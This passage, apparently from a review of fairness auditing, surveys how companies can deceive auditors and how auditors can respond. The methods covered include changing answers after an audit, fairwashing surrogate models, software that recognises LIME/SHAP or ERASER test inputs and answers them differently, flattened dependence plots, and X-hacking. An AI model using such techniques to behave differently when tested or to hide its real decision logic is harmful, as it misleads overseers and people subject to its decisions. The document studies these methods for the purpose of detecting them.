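In other cases, the reason for a mismatch is much less clear. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits*, by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, mentions two at Facebook. Researchers who received data through a programme called Social Science One later learned that the data was inconsistent. Critics of a separate study of political polarisation found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* also cites work on TikTok, whose official interface for researchers returned data that did not match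 what users saw. A faulty export or an unrelated update could explain any of these mismatches, so they are not evidence of cheating by themselves, but they do show that official data can be wrong.

These cases show that companies have had the means and sometimes the motive to treat a tester differently. None of them involved a fairness score, so they don't show how often this happens in fairness audits.

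### Manipulation-proof auditing

Suppose a company answers every query honestly and changes its model afterwards. The auditor can send the same queries again, so the company has to keep those answers the same, but it can change all the others. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked whether an auditor could choose queries that would make such a change harmless. They call an audit manipulation-proof if

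|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε, for every possible model h that gives the same answers to the audited queries

Here μ(h) is the gap in selection rates under model h, μ̂ is the auditor's estimate, and ε is the largest error the auditor will accept. An ordinary audit needs μ̂ to be within ε of the true gap only for the current model, while a manipulation-proof audit needs this for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers.

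An auditor who checks a random sample may estimate the gap between two groups accurately, but the company can still change its model afterward. In Yan and Zhang's example, everyone in one group gets the same answer, and the auditor checks a random half of the other group. The company can then change its answers for the unchecked half, which could move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

The auditor can do better if they know what type of model the company uses. A linear model's decisions on a few borderline applicants reveal a lot about its weights, and therefore about its decisions on everyone else. Yan and Zhang describe a method that chooses each query to narrow the range of possible gaps as quickly as it can. No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case, but the calculation is impractical, so they also give an approximate version.

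In *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues tested the approximate version on COMPAS data with linear models and decision trees, and found it was never substantially better than random sampling.

A later proof explains why clever queries may not help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. With such a model, an answer about one applicant gives no information about the next, so it makes no difference which applicants the auditor picks within each group. Only the numbers matter. The distance between the highest and lowest gap that the company could still produce is

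2 − (share of men audited + share of women audited)

Before any audit, the gap between men's and women's selection rates could be anything from 1 (every man and no woman selected) to −1 (the reverse), so the distance between the largest and smallest possible gaps is 2. If the auditor checks 50 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women, that distance falls only to 1.8. No black-box strategy can do better than a random sample with the same number of people from each group, and this is also true if the auditor doesn't know what type of model the company uses.

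Few real models can produce every possible pattern, but the researchers proved a similar result for models that can memorise the audited answers and follow a different pattern for nearly everyone else. In their experiments, the auditor checked 10% of the records. With the most flexible models, the distance was almost 2 on two of three datasets. Linear models left much less room for change on the two larger datasets.

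Random audits are still useful despite these results, because a random sample gives a good estimate of the gap in whatever system answered the queries. However, the company can change most of its other answers later.

### How far the gap can grow

Verma and colleagues bound that freedom at (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions worth reversing, B is the number of records checked, and s is the size of the larger group. If a certified tool selects 200 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the gap between their selection rates is zero. A company that wanted to favour men could select the 300 rejected men and reject the 200 selected women, so N is 500. Each group has 500 people, so s is also 500.

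The gap can rise by (500 − 100)/500 = 0.8 if the auditor checks 100 records, and by 0.2 if the auditor checks 400. These figures are exact for the best possible audit when the groups are the same size.

The best possible audit is hard to carry out. It checks only people whose decisions the company would want to reverse, so the auditor would have to know the decisions, and which group the company wanted to favour, before choosing the records. About half of a random sample would be men the company had selected and women it had rejected, and the company would leave those decisions alone. After a random audit of 400 records, the gap could therefore rise by about 0.6. Verma and colleagues' formula gives a similar figure, 0.58, for the best audit that includes equal numbers of men and women and estimates the original gap to within 5 percentage points.

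The bound also assumes a company that knows which records the auditor checked and doesn't care about accuracy. If the 100 audited records were all rejected men, the company would reach a gap of 0.8 by selecting 400 men and no women. Few employers would want that result, and a simple count of live decisions would expose it.

When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regression or a neural network, the gaps stayed well below the bound. On COMPAS data, the logistic regression could change very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 records. It uses the same weights for everyone, so a change that favoured men would usually alter some of the audited answers too.

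This is reassuring only if the company relies on such a model for every decision. Godinot and colleagues assume in their 2026 paper that the company adds a rule to override individual answers, and the type of model underneath does not limit a company that does this.

### Checking answers against independent evidence

An auditor can also look for signs that a company altered its answers during the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose collecting cases with known correct answers, such as applications that independent experts have judged. If the system disagrees with the experts more often than a good model would, the auditor treats its answers as suspicious. This can work because changing answers to close a fairness gap often makes them less accurate.

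The company must not know what the auditor expects, so the auditor can't safely rely on a public dataset. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company with this knowledge can always find answers that look both fair and honest, provided the auditor's expectations allow for a system that is both, as they should.

Keeping the expectations private is not enough. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census records, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points without being flagged. Even with audits of up to 5,000 cases, the gap a company could hide fell to about zero in only one of four tests, which involved telling whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. Hiring is harder to judge, so a company could pass off altered answers as ordinary errors.

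The method fails completely if the correct answers show no gap between groups, as in the hiring example, where half the men and half the women are qualified. An employer that selected 20 additional qualified women to mislead the auditor would bring its answers closer to the experts' judgments, so the deception would look like better hiring.

A two-source audit avoids this problem by comparing the official answers with decisions that users actually received. Suppose that some applicants tell the auditor whether they got an interview, and the auditor includes their applications among its queries. The chance of catching at least one changed answer is

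1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here m is the number of answers the company changed, n is the number of queries, k is the number of queries whose real outcome the auditor knows, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise one of those k queries. If the company changes 20 of 400 answers and the auditor knows 20 real outcomes, the chance of detection is 64% when the company recognises none of the 20 queries. It falls to 40% if the company recognises half of them and leaves those answers unchanged.

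The auditor can improve these odds by choosing women who were rejected, because the employer would change only those outcomes. About 140 of the 200 women in the audit would be rejected. If all 20 known outcomes were among these rejections, and the employer recognised none of them, the chance would rise to about 95%.

The applicants who share their results don't have to be typical, because the auditor compares two answers about the same person. They would have to be typical if the auditor used their results to estimate the gap. A mismatch can have an innocent explanation, such as a recruiter overruling the tool or the employer updating it between the two dates. The auditor should therefore ask for the version number and the log of the original decision before accusing anyone. It may be hard to find enough volunteers, particularly among people who never learned that software had screened them.

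### Surprise visits and hidden queries

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that regulators currently have to warn a platform before an audit. A platform that receives every query in one batch can also work out which answers to change before it replies. It has less opportunity to do this if the auditor submits applications one at a time through the ordinary website. But the platform may block an account that sends many queries, or it may recognize the audit from applications that look artificial.

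Repeated audits can detect a model that changes after the first audit, provided that the auditor uses new records each time. If a company had to keep its answers to the first 200 records but let the overall gap between men and women grow from 0 to 20 percentage points, retesting those records would not reveal the change. A new random sample of 100 men and 100 women would show a statistically significant gap about five times in six. This assumes that the company answers the second audit with the model it actually uses, so surprise matters here too.

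Companies can have legitimate reasons to change a model between audits, such as retraining it on new data, so *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing* argues that requiring identical answers is too strict. It adapts Yan and Zhang's method to tolerate a few changed answers. This cut up to 400 queries for decision trees, about two-thirds of the total, but was slightly slower than random sampling for linear models.

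An auditor who has to announce the audit can still hide which answers will be checked. The 2026 paper uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases. The company records its answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which lets the auditor detect any later change. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of answers without the company learning which. Retrieving one entry from a one-gigabyte database took about an eighth of a second.

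In a test by Godinot and colleagues on COMPAS data, a company wanted to hide half of a racial gap of 16 percentage points. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it needed to change 39 answers, and an auditor who knew 50 of the true answers would have caught it 68% of the time. When the audit used hidden queries, the company changed 156 of 2,778 answers, and the detection rate rose to 90%.

The real benefit is probably smaller, because those 156 changes would remove the whole gap, and the company needs to remove only part of it to have the 80% chance of passing that the researchers assumed. An ordinary sampling calculation suggests that about 94 changes would be enough, and the auditor would then catch the company about 75% of the time. Hidden queries also helped little when one group was very small. In a test on hate speech data, where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, the detection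 rate was under 3% with or without them.

### Inspecting the model and proving which one is in use

Godinot and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that regulators should have more than black-box access because queries have these limits. An auditor with a copy of the model can use it to check the decision on every past applicant. An auditor who also has the surrounding code can look for a rule that recognises test queries. A surrogate model can't replace this access because it may hide the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

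Inspection fails if the company hands over a model that it doesn't use. To check, the auditor can run past applications through the model it was given and compare the results with the log of live decisions. The company also keeps the log, so the auditor should confirm some entries with the applicants.

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. The company would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the company cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. With each decision, the company would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing how the model works, that the committed model produced that result. If the auditor had certified the same model, anyone could check that the decision came from the certified model.

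Researchers have built parts of such a system. The 2026 paper describes methods for proving that a developer trained a decision tree under a fairness requirement, for letting an auditor test a model without seeing it, and for certifying fairness on the data a system receives in use. These methods need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call the cryptographic approach more intrusive and technically restrictive than their own, and say that it has yet to be adopted. Secure hardware is an alternative. A protected chip confirms which program it is running, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

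A proof also covers only the calculation it describes. An employer could enter false details about an applicant, let recruiters ignore the tool's result, or send some applications to another system altogether. A regulator could prevent the use of another system by requiring a proof with every decision and letting applicants check their own. An applicant rejected without a valid proof would then have grounds for a complaint.

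## Explanations that hide what drives the decision

An auditor who has confirmed which model is in use still has to find out what drives its decisions. Companies usually provide an explanation, but it can leave out a protected attribute, such as sex, that the model relies on. Sometimes the explanation misdescribes the model. In other cases it is accurate, but the company chose that model because its explanation looked good.

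### Surrogate models that are fairer than the original

A company can offer an auditor a surrogate model, such as a short list of if-then rules, to read instead of the complex model it imitates. The auditor will normally check the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the complex model's, but a surrogate with high fidelity can still look fairer than the original.

A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.95 can differ from the hiring tool about 50 rejected women. If it accepts them, it selects 200 of the 500 women instead of 150, so its impact ratio is 0.8 instead of 0.6 and it passes the four-fifths rule. If it accepted 100 of the rejected women, its fidelity would be 0.90 and it would show no gap at all. To hide a gap in selection rates completely, a surrogate needs to disagree with the model on only this share of cases:

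gap × smaller group's share of the applicants

For the hiring tool, this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If women made up only a tenth of the applicants, a surrogate could hide the same gap with a fidelity of 0.98.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that a company could find such surrogates automatically. They imagined a group of people who complain together about unfair decisions and demand an explanation. Their program searched for lists of rules that mostly agreed with the model but had a smaller gap in selection rates. They then kept the list that agreed with the model most often among those with at most half the model's gap.

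On US census data, where the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.13 for the model and 0.058 for the surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.908, meaning it disagreed with the model on 9.2% of answers. Hiding that much of the gap would require changing at most 3.6% of the answers, so most of the disagreement probably came from the simplicity of the rules. An auditor who expects a short list of rules to make some mistakes would have no reason to be suspicious. A tool that ranks features by influence ranked being male second for the model and last for the surrogate.

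The result on the COMPAS data was weaker. The surrogate reduced a racial gap from 0.17 to 0.080, but its fidelity was only 0.748, meaning it disagreed with the model's decisions for about a quarter of the people it covered. An auditor should reject an explanation that inaccurate.

Companies have even more freedom to choose an explanation when they explain one decision to one person. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. For each woman, the program found a list of rules that also rejected her and showed no gap between men and women with similar records. The rules had to match the model's decision only for her, and she could not check what they would have decided about anyone else.

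### Why a drop in fidelity is a poor alarm

An explanation tailored to one group of complainants might fail when the auditor tries it on other people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this with four datasets, four types of complex model, three types of surrogate and four fairness metrics. The table shows their results for surrogates based on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Each of these surrogates was less than half as unfair as the model it explained.

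| Data | Groups compared | Gap in the original models' selection rates | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | Men and women | 16 to 17 points | Above 92% |
| Portuguese bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and others | 9 to 10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 24 to 28 points | Above 81% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Men and women | 2 to 3 points | Above 90% |

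The credit card figure means little, because halving a gap of 3 points requires changing less than 1% of the answers. The census and COMPAS results are more worrying because the gaps to hide were much larger.

The surrogates did almost as well on people whose data the company had not used to build them. They often matched the decisions of other models too. On the census data, a surrogate built to explain a neural network had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model. This is to be expected, since models trained on the same data agree about most people. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old misleading explanation.

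Most of the surrogates did not lose much fidelity, so Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot rely on fidelity or changes in it, although an auditor could have caught the ones that lost a lot. They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that imitate the model well. If the range is wide, the company had a choice of explanations, and the auditor can ask why it offered one of the fairer ones.

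A plaintiff could also use a surrogate like this against the company by proposing it as a less discriminatory alternative, if it is simpler and fairer than the model and agrees with it 95% of the time. The plaintiff would still have to show that the surrogate predicts real outcomes about as well as the model does, because fidelity measures only agreement with the model.

### Comparing fidelity across groups

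A better check is to look at which people's decisions the surrogate gets wrong. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a detector based on a theoretical result about honest surrogates.

They proved that even an honest surrogate tends to make an unfair model look fairer. Let T be the share of the people selected by the model whom the surrogate also selects, and F the share of the people rejected by the model whom the surrogate selects. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

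surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

A surrogate that imitates its model perfectly has T = 1 and F = 0, and shows the model's whole gap in selection rates. Any imperfect surrogate shows a smaller gap, because random mistakes push the two groups' selection rates towards each other. So a smaller gap in the surrogate is not, by itself, evidence of cheating.

The difference between an honest and a manipulated surrogate lies in how the errors fall. Here are two surrogates for the hiring tool, with the same fidelity:

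| | Honest surrogate | Manipulated surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fidelity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fidelity (men / women) | 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| T (men / women) | 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| F (men / women) | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.29 |
| Selection rate (men / women) | 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

The honest surrogate shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.16. The manipulated one removes it, and all of its mistakes are about women.

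The detector calculates these rates for each group and combines the differences into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence is above a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as manipulated. The auditor needs to query the surrogate and know the model's decisions about the people who complained, but doesn't need access to the model. In one test on COMPAS data, halving a surrogate's gap roughly quadrupled the divergence.

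Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the detector and searches for the fairest surrogate that will pass. One model had a racial gap of 0.214. The company could offer a surrogate with no gap when the detector's threshold was 0.2, but when the threshold was 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107.

The researchers regard this as a success, but 0.107 is half the true gap, and a company may not need to hide more than that. If a surrogate halved the hiring tool's gap by selecting more women, the surrogate's impact ratio would be 0.8. A stricter threshold would let companies hide less, but it would also flag more companies that have hidden nothing. A surrogate may imitate a model less well for a small group because it had fewer examples to learn from, and Popoola and Sheppard cite research that found explanations were systematically worse for minorities.

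The detector's data also have a simpler use. An auditor who knows each complainant's group and the model's decision in each case can calculate the model's own selection rates without looking at the surrogate. The detector itself tests whether the company doctored its explanation, which matters if the company admits a gap in those rates but offers the surrogate as proof that legitimate factors cause it.

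### LIME and SHAP on unrealistic inputs

An auditor can run feature attribution methods such as LIME or SHAP directly on the company's model, without needing a simplified version from the company. These methods can still be manipulated because they test the model on altered applications, many of which describe applicants who could not exist.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to turn this weakness into an attack on both methods. When the researchers plotted real COMPAS records alongside the altered copies that LIME makes, the two sets were easy to tell apart. A company's software can tell them apart too, so it can make biased decisions about real people and use a harmless rule for the unrealistic copies. LIME fits its explanation mostly to the copies, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

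The models built to test this each used only one sensitive feature: race for COMPAS, the white share of the population for a dataset on crime in US communities, and gender for German credit. The harmless rule used either a made-up feature or, for the credit data, loan payments relative to income.

| Data | Cases where LIME no longer ranked the sensitive feature first | The same for SHAP | Real cases where the version built to fool SHAP kept the biased decision |
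|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero before the manipulation. Afterward, it gave race zero and the made-up feature 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. SHAP values must add up to the full change in output, which tends to spread the credit over several features when no single one stands out. When the harmless rule used two made-up features instead of one, the manipulation removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases. The versions built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased model in every real case, but those built to fool SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of real decisions, so a company using them to hide discrimination would have had to discriminate less consistently.

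These models were extreme, and a simple table of decisions by race would have exposed the COMPAS one immediately. The experiment is more relevant to a company that has a known gap in selection rates and claims that income or experience explains it.

Running both LIME and SHAP is a useful precaution because software built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although software built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME as well. Changing LIME's settings made no difference, and neither did modestly changing the reference records that SHAP uses to fill in missing features.

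Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), which uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) cites another by Carmichael and Scheirer (2023). An auditor can also compare real applicants who differ in sex and little else, so that the software has no artificial inputs to recognise.

### Dependence plots in insurance

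US insurance regulators rely on partial dependence plots, which show how each factor relates to the predicted claims. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to provide these plots and explain the pattern.

On a plot for driver's age, the height of the curve at 20 is the average prediction after the analyst sets every customer's age to 20. Suppose three-quarters of the altered records are impossible, because they describe a 20-year-old who has held a licence for decades. Suppose also that the model predicts 0.30 claims a year for believable 20-year-olds, twice the average of 0.15 for all customers. If the insurer's software answers 0.10 for the impossible records, the curve at age 20 will be

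0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15

This is exactly the average, so a plot treated this way at every age would be flat. It would suggest that age has no effect, even though real 20-year-olds still paid based on a prediction of 0.30.

Xin, Hooker and Huang did this with about 100,000 French motor insurance records in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), which a journal published in 2025 under a different title. Driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with how long the driver had held a licence. According to Huang, in *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you*, the original curve for driver's age rose from about 0.140 to 0.160 claims as drivers got older, while the manipulated curve stayed near 0.142. The same software also flattened the curve for the car's value.

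The researchers also flattened the curves for age and race on the COMPAS data, where the features were less closely related. In a simulation with six features, where each pair had a correlation of only 0.3, they made an important feature look irrelevant and an irrelevant one look important. On average, the software still gave the original prediction in 92% of real cases.

The other 8% hurts the company and could help the auditor detect the manipulation. The software will mistake some real but unusual customers, such as someone who learned to drive at 60, for impossible ones and give them the substitute prediction. The method also needs features that are related to one another. If age had nothing to do with the rest of a customer's record, every altered record would be believable, and the software could not tell which ones were made for the plot.

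Huang and Hooker, in an article for the Wharton School, call the result "interpretability arbitrage" because the explanations satisfy regulators while the decisions stay the same. Xin and colleagues think the approach could also get around a Californian rule that three mandatory factors must count for more in car insurance prices than any optional ones. They did not test this on Californian prices, but in their simulation the manipulated feature lost importance on a standard measure, which is how much worse the predictions become when a feature's values are shuffled.

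The best check is to look at the individual curves behind the average. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one customer changes as the analyst varies that customer's age. After the manipulation, many of these curves jump where the age stops being plausible given the rest of the customer's record. The auditor has to see all the curves, because a summary showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles hid most of the evidence. The International Actuarial Association's *Questions from the Model Risk Management Webinar* (2025) gives the same advice, though Xin and colleagues warn that a more careful manipulation might make the jumps less obvious.

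The auditor can also look for predictions that make no sense. In the example above, if only a tenth of the altered records were impossible, the software could flatten the curve only by predicting an average of −1.2 claims for those records. A table of correlations between features can therefore suggest where a company has the most room to hide something. Another check is to fit an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature, to the software's predictions for real customers. If the additive model's curve for age rises but the partial dependence plot is flat, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

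Huang and Hooker recommend examining the actual predictions for real groups of customers, such as each age band. Such a test can still miss discrimination if it is poorly designed. A workshop report from the Actuaries Institute describes research on 34 car insurers in Illinois. Standard regulatory methods detected proxy discrimination at none of them, but corrected methods detected a statistically significant effect at all 34. At 16 of them, the effect exceeded a threshold for substantive discrimination.

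### Choosing a model for its explanation

A company can get the explanation it wants without adding hidden software, most simply by picking from several explanations of the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, and not mention that belonging to the favoured group would have done so too. Both explanations may be true.

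The company can also choose among models, since many equally accurate ones usually exist. Sharma and colleagues call this X-hacking, after p-hacking. An analyst trains many models, discards those that aren't accurate enough, and keeps one whose SHAP values support the desired conclusion. Other experts could accept every step, and the published SHAP values are real.

A company can hide a feature's influence by using another feature that overlaps with it. Suppose that in some hiring data all the women have a career gap and none of the men do. One model takes 0.2 off every woman's score, and another takes 0.2 off the score of everyone with a gap. The two models give identical scores. But if half the applicants are women, the usual SHAP calculation gives sex a value of −0.1 for each woman in the first model and zero in the second. The company can use the second model and truthfully report that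 sex contributed nothing.

The explanation of the second model is faithful, because the model does use the career gap. It misleads only readers who take it to mean that women are no worse off. A SHAP calculation that averages only over realistic combinations of features would do better. It would give sex and the career gap −0.05 each in both models, because each feature can be inferred from the other.

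Sharma and colleagues tested how easily an analyst could find such models in 23 public datasets. They trained a standard model on each, noted its most important feature, and looked for a model at least as accurate in which that feature was not among the top three. They first ran ordinary software that automatically searches for accurate models, spending an hour on each dataset, and examined the explanations afterwards. For about a third of the datasets, they found no such model. For another third, nearly every more accurate model had different top features, so an analyst might get the wanted explanation without trying.

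They then wrote a search that optimized for both accuracy and the desired explanation. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of those took under six minutes each, and the German credit data took 55. In a longer test on the four most important features of each dataset, the search still failed for 20 of the 92 features after 12 hours. The researchers' simulations suggest this happens because a feature that carries information found in no other feature is hard to replace without losing accuracy.

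Analysts can also reverse the direction of an effect by choosing a different model. In heart disease data, greater height lowered the predicted risk in several models that were more accurate than the standard one, while the standard model showed an increase or no clear trend.

The study is limited evidence about discrimination. It targeted whichever features were important, not protected attributes, and most of its data had nothing to do with hiring or lending. It calculated SHAP values from 100 cases per model, so some changes in rank may be due to chance. It also presents no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice. Still, a protected attribute often overlaps with many other features, which makes X-hacking easy.

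An auditor with the raw data can repeat the search and draw a histogram of the SHAP values that reasonable models produce. If the company's value for sex lies at the edge, the company may have searched for a model that produces it. This is only a hint, because with 14 features there is about an even chance that at least one feature's value falls in the most extreme 5% by luck, if the features are independent. The check also fails where reasonable models disagree widely, because then almost any value looks ordinary.

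Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the auditor compare the steps in the company's code with those in its report and with normal practice in the field. Another check they suggest is for companies to preregister their analysis, provided that the plan covers the types of model and the settings they will try. As with d-hacking, the auditor would learn more from a log of every model the company trained than from the one it chose.

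### Explanations when the company and the auditor disagree

Some researchers conclude that after-the-fact explanations should not be used in an audit where the company has something to hide. Popoola and Sheppard argue that such explanations cannot certify equal treatment, and cite Slack and colleagues in support. Those results do show that a company can deceive both LIME and SHAP, though SHAP less completely. Popoola and Sheppard describe fairwashing as building a stand-in model that looks fair to an auditor. The 2019 definition by Aïvodji and colleagues is broader and covers any effort to create the false impression that a company's models are fair. By that definition, a flattened dependence plot is fairwashing even though it involves no stand-in model.

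Huang helped develop the attack on dependence plots but takes a milder view, arguing that the tools are still useful to people who understand their assumptions and check the results against individual responses, real groups of customers and other methods. In the Wharton article, Huang and Hooker advise treating the plots as signals rather than proof.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different users. A developer who runs SHAP to find out why a hiring tool rejects so many women has no reason to deceive itself. If the result points to career gaps, the developer can remove that feature, retrain the tool and see whether the rejections fall. Honest mistakes are still possible, and Aïvodji and colleagues' 2021 paper mentions earlier research in which explanations misled people using them to debug a model. But a developer can test an explanation by changing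 the model, which an outside auditor usually cannot do.

Fuller access would give the auditor some of the same advantages. Xin and colleagues assume that the regulator cannot inspect the insurer's code, and Slack and colleagues assume that the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor with the model and its code could find software that treats unrealistic inputs differently. The auditor could also fit its own surrogate instead of using the company's, although even an honest surrogate would understate the gap. Inspecting the code would not expose X-hacking, because the chosen model contains nothing false. To detect X-hacking, the auditor needs the training data and the record of the search.

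So an auditor who only wants to know whether a system treats groups differently should count real decisions, not rely on explanations. Explanations become useful once the auditor has found a gap and wants to know its cause. The auditor should then choose the explanation method and the records it is applied to, and test whatever the explanation suggests. For instance, if SHAP attributes a gap to experience, women and men with equal experience should have similar chances of selection. If they don't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, whether or not anyone manipulated it.

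Regulators could also rely less on explanations by asking for models that people can read directly. Xin and colleagues recommend these wherever a complex model is not clearly more accurate. An insurer that uses an additive model can show the regulator exactly how age affects the prediction, without using synthetic customers. The regulator would still have to check outcomes, because a model that omits sex can still rely heavily on a proxy for it, such as career gaps.

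## Inflating scores for the quality of explanations

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, so even an auditor who can choose the method has to decide which one to trust. Researchers compare methods by grading how faithful each explanation is to what the model relied on. A company can quote such a grade to defend its explanation, but it can also raise the grade without improving the explanation or changing any real decision.

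The law can also require explanations to be faithful. US lenders must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, and under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that this duty still applied after the 2026 rule that dropped disparate impact from credit regulation.

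An explanation's accuracy is hard to show because nobody can directly observe the reasons behind a complex model's output, so there is usually no correct answer to grade the explanation against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Asking people whether an explanation sounds right doesn't help, since a convincing explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

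### Deleting the highlighted words

Most of these tests remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. Two of the best known come from ERASER, a benchmark for models that process text, where an explanation is a set of highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(highlighted words alone) − f(whole text)

Here f is the model's confidence in the answer it gave for the whole text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a short film review that a model rates as positive with a confidence of 0.7. Without the highlighted words, the confidence falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the model had a confidence of 0.6 given only the highlighted words, sufficiency would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Higher is better for both. (ERASER itself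 subtracts the other way round for sufficiency, so a lower score is better there.)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can conflict. Suppose a review contains two words of praise, and either one is enough to keep the model 90% confident. Highlighting only one of them gives a sufficiency of 0, which is good, but also a comprehensiveness of 0, which is bad, because the model stays confident when the highlighted word is removed. Shanklin and colleagues show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, infidelity, can conflict with both. It measures how well an explanation's numbers predict changes in the output. A company can therefore quote whichever measure makes its explanation look best.

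### Software that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues raised both ERASER scores by putting a wrapper program around the model. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a whole review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with those words removed. The wrapper passed whole reviews to the original model. It returned full confidence for the highlighted words alone and zero confidence for reviews with those words removed, which are the ideal results for the two measures.

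They tried this with three explanation methods and with words picked at random, highlighting a tenth of each review:

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sufficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (the model's internal weights on each word) | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients (the output's sensitivity to each word) | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
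| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4, and the explanations of real reviews did not change. With the wrapper, random words scored 0.65 for comprehensiveness, even though they reveal nothing about how a model works. LIME scored only 0.38 without the wrapper.

Sufficiency changed little because it had little room to improve. The original model was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the highlighted words. It was also 77.7% confident when given only the remaining words, which left a lot of room to raise comprehensiveness. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised LIME's combined score from 0.16 to 1.00, the maximum. On two other datasets, the wrapper reduced the F1 score by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some real text as altered.

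The wrapper works because altered text is easy to recognise. A review with a tenth of its words missing reads oddly, and a handful of isolated words hardly reads like a review. The detector correctly classified 85% to 94% of the film review inputs. Slack and colleagues used a similar weakness to change the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce, whereas this wrapper leaves the explanation as it is and changes only its score.

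Odd inputs can distort an honest company's score as well. Some of the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 may come from the broken sentences rather than the loss of important words. One proposed solution is to add randomly altered texts to the training data so that the model gets used to them, but this depends on the company's cooperation. Another, called ROAR, removes the important features from the data and trains a new model on what is left, so it tests a different model from the one in use.

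An auditor could also score random highlights. These scored 0.01 on the film reviews with the unwrapped model, so a high score would suggest that the model reacts to the removal of any words. But Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each highlighting method, so it is unclear how often this check would expose a wrapper built for another method. Inspecting the code would be more reliable.

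### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also score well by containing the answer instead of the evidence for it, a problem researchers call encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine a method that explains a diagnosis by highlighting one fact about the patient: height if the patient probably has pneumonia, hair colour if the patient probably has a cold. Neither fact is a symptom, but anyone who knows the code can tell the diagnosis from which fact is highlighted. The explanation would therefore get an excellent score on a test that measures only how well it predicts the diagnosis.

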